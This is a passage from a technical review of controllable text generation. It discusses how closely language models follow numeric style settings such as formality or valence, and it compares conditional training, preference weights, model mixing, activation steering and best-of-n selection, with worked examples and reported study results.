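| Writing the better answer or scoring it | No | Yes, both used the same labelled pairs |
| Preference labels with or without human comments | Yes | No, the comments were additional work |
| Expert's full assessments or scores alone | Yes | No, the number of outputs was equal but people would need longer to write the assessments |

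All the comparisons with equal rater time test the form of the feedback. In those that test its content, raters always do more work for the written version.

The size of this advantage depends on how long a comment takes to write. If writing one takes three times as long as making a comparison, the 12,000 comments that Li and colleagues used would take as long as 36,000 comparisons. With the same effort, a developer could have labelled 96,000 pairs instead of 60,000, so the right baseline for their method would be a reward model trained on 96,000 labels.

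The true ratio may be lower when answers are long, because an annotator has to read both answers whether or not they also write a comment. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, highlighting passages and ticking reasons added only 9% to the time for a comparison, though writing full sentences would take longer. Comments are also more worthwhile when outputs are limited or only a few experts can judge them, since it may then be impossible to collect more comparisons.

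## Whether a generator can follow a finer setting

Precise training labels don't guarantee precise control. If a user asks for a formality of 0.75 and gets the same kind of text as at 0.70, the second decimal place gives the user no extra control.

Recent measurements show that models respond weakly to finer settings. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write with a chosen valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated it is), each from −1 to 1. For each one-point increase in the requested value, measured valence rose by only 0.26 and measured arousal by 0.13. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for text with a chosen formality from 0 to 1, and a 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average. Models also make changes that nobody requested. In *A Course Correction in Steerability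 Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite texts and found that the unrequested part of the change was typically 72% as large as the whole change.

### Request a level, then measure it

To test a setting, a researcher keeps the prompt the same, requests several levels of a quality and scores the outputs. Four figures describe the response:

- the error, which is the average distance between the requested and the achieved level
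- the monotonicity, usually a rank correlation, which is high if higher requests produce higher levels
- the gain, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the achieved levels
- the side effects, which are changes in qualities that the request didn't mention

If $t$ is the requested level, $a(t)$ the achieved level, and $\bar t$ and $\bar a$ are their averages, the gain is

$$G=\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,(a(t)-\bar a)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

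A model that follows every request exactly has a gain of 1, and a model that ignores the setting has a gain of 0.

Take an invented model with a gain of 0.4, whose outputs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Requested formality | Average achieved | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

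If a user generates one text at 0.20 and one at 0.80, the second is more formal 96% of the time. At 0.70 and 0.75, the second is more formal only 56% of the time, which is close to chance. The user would have to average 144 texts at each setting to separate 0.70 from 0.75 as reliably as single texts separate 0.20 from 0.80. Single texts are that reliable only when the settings are at least 0.6 apart, and the scale from 0 to 1 fits only two such settings. For single outputs from this model, a control with two settings would work almost as well as the continuous scale.

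The averages in the table rise steadily, so they correlate perfectly with the requests even though the model undershoots. Kim and Khalid found the same combination in practice, with a correlation of 0.94 and a gain of 0.26.

A developer who knows the gain can partly correct for it, for instance by entering 0.80 when the user wants 0.62. But a result of 0.80 would need a request of 1.25, which is off the scale, and the correction doesn't reduce the random variation between outputs.

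The average error can also mislead. Cheng and colleagues compare their 14-billion-parameter model's error of 0.25 with 0.33 for random levels of formality. But if the requests were spread evenly, a model that always wrote text with a formality of 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25. The correlations, unlike the average error, show that the larger models did respond to the requested level.

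If a method steers its outputs with a scorer, the same scorer will probably overstate the method's success. *ScoreDial* (2026), a study of image generation, therefore checks its results with a second scorer. It generates images from the same random noise at requested scores of 0.1 and 0.9, then measures how much the second scorer's rating changes. The rating changed little when the requested score was written into the prompt as a number.

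### What a formality of 0.7 means

Language models represent a number in a prompt as one or more tokens, like any other text. The usual training loss does not account for 0.70 being closer to 0.75 than to 0.20, so the model has to learn this from examples. In *AttriCtrl*, Chen, Duan and colleagues attribute a similar problem in image generators to text encoders, which handle discrete tokens rather than continuous values.

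Kim and Khalid tested this explanation by replacing the written number with a learned embedding, a set of continuous values that a small network computes from the target. The gain for valence was no higher than 0.21, so the written format was not the bottleneck, at least in their experiment.

Models can also follow numbers well when the scale has an obvious meaning. When Cheng and colleagues asked Gemma3-4B for a string of a specific length from 1 to 10 characters, the results matched the requests almost perfectly, but the same model did poorly on formality. A model can learn from ordinary text what a length of five characters means, but a formality of 0.7 is defined only by the scorer.

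Examples help show a model what a setting means. With five examples in the prompt and up to five rounds of dialogue, Qwen3-4B's median error on formality fell to 0.09. It could reach every level, within a tolerance of 0.1, from at least 90% of the conversation openings, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Although the models received both the measured formality and the target after each attempt, they often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

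### Too few extreme examples

Kim and Khalid trace the weak response to the training data. They sampled several candidate replies for each prompt and target, scored them with a regressor (a model that predicts valence and arousal), and used DPO to train the policy to prefer the candidate closer to the target. Under standard sampling, the most extreme candidate for each prompt had an average absolute valence of only 0.22. If the target were 1, the most pleasant tone possible, and the candidates scored 0.05 and 0.22, DPO would train the policy to prefer the 0.22 reply. After training, a request for 1 produced text that scored about 0.19.

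The researchers then spread the targets evenly over the whole range, which raised the gain for valence from 0.26 to 0.33. Sampling 16 candidates at a higher temperature, which makes unusual text more likely, raised it to 0.40. Qwen3-8B reached 0.44 with the same changes. The gain for arousal hardly improved on the Llama model, where even the larger pool of candidates rarely contained excited text.

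Part of the undershoot may come from the regressor used to measure it. The regressor was trained on EmoBank, whose sentences are mostly neutral, and such a model tends to give moderate scores even to extreme text. The researchers found the same undershoot with a second regressor, but if both were trained on the same sentences, both could have the same bias. They didn't ask readers how excited the replies seemed.

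Conditional training on scores also has a shortage of extreme examples. If the rewards in a dataset follow a normal distribution, only about 135 of 100,000 texts score more than three standard deviations above the average. The model has to learn what the highest settings mean from those few texts, and recording the scores to more decimal places wouldn't add any examples in that range.

A request can also fall outside the training data. If no training text scored above 0.9, the data don't show what a text scoring 1.2 would look like. A combination of scores can also be missing from the data even when each score appears separately. For example, a dataset may contain very short answers and very thorough answers but none that are both, so it has no example of an answer with top scores for both brevity and thoroughness.

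### Qualities that move together

Chang and colleagues scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length, and asked models to change three of the four at a time. The requests were in words, such as "make this slightly more formal", and the researchers grouped the measured changes into ranges that matched the wording so that a model didn't have to guess an exact number.

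One evaluation method treats the original text, the target and the output as points $z_0$, $z^*$ and $\hat z$. The steering error is the distance $\|z^*-\hat z\|$. Miscalibration is the part of this error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, $\|z^*-z_0\|$. Side effects are measured by the part at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change, $\|\hat z-z_0\|$.

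Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. The steering error is the distance between the requested and returned scores, $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}=0.36$. The model made half the requested change in difficulty, so the miscalibration is $0.2/0.4=0.5$. The side effects are the unrequested change in formality divided by the total change, $0.3/0.36=0.83$.

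On the full test, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random levels. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects hardly improved. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Difficulty and formality usually rise together in ordinary writing, and the models seem to have learned this. Llama-3.3-70B's steering error was 0.404 when a request moved both in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal".

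Some side effects occur because the text's attributes are linked, not because the generator is at fault. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) points out that simplifying a passage changes its length and that shortening it can remove facts. For example, no training method can make a generator explain a tax rule fully in ten words.

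Chang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the steering error as a penalty. This smaller test covered only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table shows averages.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained model, best of 128 outputs | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
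| Penalty for miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Penalty for side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Penalty for the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's side effects look small because it often changed very little. In 13% of cases it returned the original text, which gives no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. Training on the full error more than halved the steering error and ended the copying. A reward that measures the distance to a target can therefore make a generator much more responsive.

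The trained model also did as well on requests for opposite changes as on requests for matching ones, which the researchers interpreted as better separation of the two qualities. But the gap closed mainly because side effects on matching requests, the easier kind, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those on opposite requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Putting scores or weights into the prompt

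Developers have several ways to give a model a setting.

| Setting | What is continuous | What the developer trains | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer scores in the prompt (SteerLM) | Nothing | One model, on scored answers | Answer quality at chosen settings |
| Real-valued rewards in the prompt (Rewards-in-Context) | The requested rewards | One model, on scored answers | Trade-off between average rewards |
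| Direction of preference weights in the prompt | The direction | One model, with several rewards | Trade-off between average rewards |
| Interpolated parameters (Rewarded Soups) | The mixing weights | One model per quality | Trade-off between average rewards |
| Mixed predictions during decoding | The mixing weights | One model per quality | Trade-off between average rewards |
| Fixed push to the activations | The strength of the push | Usually nothing in the generator | Strength of the quality, coherence |
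| Activations edited towards a target | The target score | A small network that predicts scores | Distance to the target, exact hits |

SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2023, applies conditional training to several qualities at once. A separate model scores each training answer, for example "helpfulness 4, verbosity 2", and the generator learns to produce the answer from the question and the scores. A user can then change the scores, but because they are integers, each quality has only a few levels. Quark's quantile tokens have a similar limit, though SteerLM's levels have a fixed meaning.

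Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, writes real-valued rewards into the prompt instead, then adds a round of data that the model generates itself. Its setting accepts any decimal, but the model may not tell neighbouring decimals apart. None of the studies above compared how well the same generator follows requests when trained on five levels and when trained on decimals, so they don't show how much a finer label adds to control.

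With directional preference methods, the user specifies a trade-off between rewards instead of a reward level. A user might enter the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ for completeness and brevity, and the model learns to maximise 0.8 times the first reward plus 0.6 times the second. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, note that this approach and Rewards-in-Context both need only one trained model, while methods that optimise a fixed weighted reward need a new model for every set of weights.

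Equal steps in a reward weight can have very unequal effects, and a weight of 0.8 on completeness doesn't mean a completeness of 0.8. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a long answer or a short one. The long answer has rewards of 1 for completeness and 0 for brevity, and the short one has the reverse. If completeness has weight $w$ and brevity $1-w$, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ writes the long answer with odds of $\exp\big((2w-1)/\beta\big)$. With $\beta=0.1$, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share of long answers from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds less than two percentage points. Changing the weight only changes how often the policy writes each of the two answers, so it never writes one of medium length.

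Users may not know which weights they want. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that doesn't need weights from the user. At each step, the method computes the weights under which the model would do worst and chooses text that does well under them. This protects the weakest quality, such as safety, but takes away the user's control.

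### Mixing models

A developer can also train one model for each quality and mix the models when a user makes a request. Rewarded Soups mixes their parameters. If $\theta_1$ is the parameters of a model trained for helpfulness and $\theta_2$ is those of a model trained for humour, the mixture is $w\theta_1+(1-w)\theta_2$. Both models must have the same architecture and starting point.

Shi and colleagues mix the predictions instead, which follows more directly from the theory. Each model, if training has worked, has the form $\pi_i(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$, where $R_i$ is its reward. Raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

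$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\Big)$$

when the weights sum to 1. This is the best policy for the weighted reward, and the developer gets it without further training. The formula applies to whole answers. In practice, the method applies it one token at a time and picks the top token, which is an approximation.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, mixing models' parameters cannot always produce the best policy for a weighted combination of rewards. In their 2024 experiments with Llama 2, mixing the models' predictions earned 12.8% more reward overall than mixing their parameters when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. Mixing predictions did worse than a model trained specifically for each balance of harmlessness and humour, and it requires running several models at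 once.

For pairs of qualities, the researchers varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and plotted the average rewards. The plot shows whether the method offers good compromises, but not whether a user can get a particular level of humour, because the weights don't specify a level.

### Editing internal activations

Activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. *VISPA* (2026) gives the general form

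$$\hat h = h+\lambda v$$

where $h$ is the activation at some layer and token, $v$ is a direction associated with a quality such as joy, and $\lambda$ is the strength. The strength can take any value, but it has no natural unit. A developer has to find out by experiment how joyful a text with $\lambda=0.2$ is.

The usable range of steering strengths can be narrow. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) used eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 to study how people perceive steered emotions. It left out higher values because the text had often lost coherence in preliminary tests. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute such damage to applying the same change across the whole network, even though many behaviours depend on only a small part of it. They instead edit the weights of selected components, which in their tests improved safety by 17.2%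 over the best steering method at the same level of performance on other tasks.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, aim at a level directly. They train a small network $V$ to predict, from the activations partway through an answer, what score the finished answer will get. If the user wants a score of $\tau$, the method repeatedly adjusts the activations by

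$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha\,\nabla_h\big(V(h)-\tau\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is proportional to $V(h)-\tau$, so the push shrinks as the predicted score approaches the target and reverses if it goes too far. A fixed push of $\lambda v$ has no such stopping point.

The method was tested on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, with five qualities scored from 0 to 4. Among the answers that missed the target without steering, the method made 6.6% to 30.7% match it exactly, depending on the model and target. Writing the scores into the prompt did this for 2.2% to 9.5%.

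An exact hit requires all five scores to match, so the percentages understate the degree of control. A method that got each score right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would match all five in only 8% of cases. The distances to the target are more informative. For one target on a coding dataset, the summed distance over the five qualities fell from 2.95 to 1.95 with the Llama model. For a high target on general questions, it fell only from 2.19 to 2.16.

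The method accepts any target on the scale, but these tests used whole numbers, so they measured control over five levels of each quality. The reward model that supplied the training scores also judged the results.

### High scores earned by luck

The highest-scoring texts in a training set include some that the scorer overrated. Suppose quality and the scorer's errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and average quality is 0.5. Texts that score 0.9 then have an average quality of only 0.7, so a model that learns perfectly from the labels will produce text of that quality on average when a user asks for 0.9. A finer scale doesn't remove this gap, which depends on the size of the errors.

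Systematic errors do more damage. If the scorer overrates long answers, the model learns that a high setting means length.

Lucky guesses limit what conditional training can achieve, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. In 10% of its attempts it reasons soundly and is always right, and in the other 90% it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. Sound reasoning accounts for $0.10/(0.10+0.225)$, or 31%, of the correct answers. Conditional training on the label "correct" makes the model imitate all the correct answers, including the lucky guesses. When a user asks for a correct answer to a new question, the model reasons soundly 31% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it is right only 48% of the time.

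Training that maximises the reward will shift the model towards sound reasoning, because sound reasoning earns an average reward of 1 and guessing earns 0.25. A conditioned model, by contrast, responds to what usually accompanied a score in the data, which is not always what caused the score.

### Choosing among several outputs

Even if a generator can't follow a fine setting, a developer can get fine control by generating many outputs, scoring them with a real-valued scorer and keeping the one closest to the target. In the invented example above, a request for 0.75 produces texts with an average formality of 0.60, and only 6.6% of them score within 0.025 of 0.75. But if the developer generates 20 texts, there is a 74% chance that at least one will score in that range.

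Chang and colleagues found that generating several outputs and keeping the best one reduces steering error. On their four-quality test, the best of four outputs from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a median steering error of 0.404, slightly lower than the 0.429 of a single output from GPT-4.1. Beyond four outputs, each doubling reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a scorer whenever someone uses the model, and it tends to select outputs that seem to hit the target only because the scorer misjudged them.

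### A number or a sentence

A number orders outputs along a known scale, so a user can move from 0.4 to 0.6 without finding a new phrase, and a developer can measure the response and correct it. Degree words order outputs less reliably. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested ten of them, from "slightly" to "drastically", in instructions telling Claude Haiku how to allocate resources. They produced only five different typical amounts, and the four weakest all had the same effect. The starting allocation influenced the result much more than the word did. That task involved numbers rather than writing style, but *SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports a similar result for stories. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for a "very negative" ending instead of a "negative" one, the measured sentiment changed little, and the endings were generally more positive than requested.

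A written instruction can call for a quality that no scale measures. "Write the egg instructions for someone who has already ruined two and is getting annoyed" implies a short, calm answer with the time in the first line. To get the same answer with numerical settings, the developer would need to provide scales for calmness, length and order, and the user would need to be able to set all three. If none of the training scores measured calmness, no setting would control it.

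Words can name a quality while a number sets its strength. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that turns a phrase in the user's prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. The slider changes the model's token probabilities during generation, without additional training for each quality. The paper reports that this gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing the intensity into the prompt as a number. In a study, 12 participants got closer to the style they wanted with the interface than with written prompts alone.
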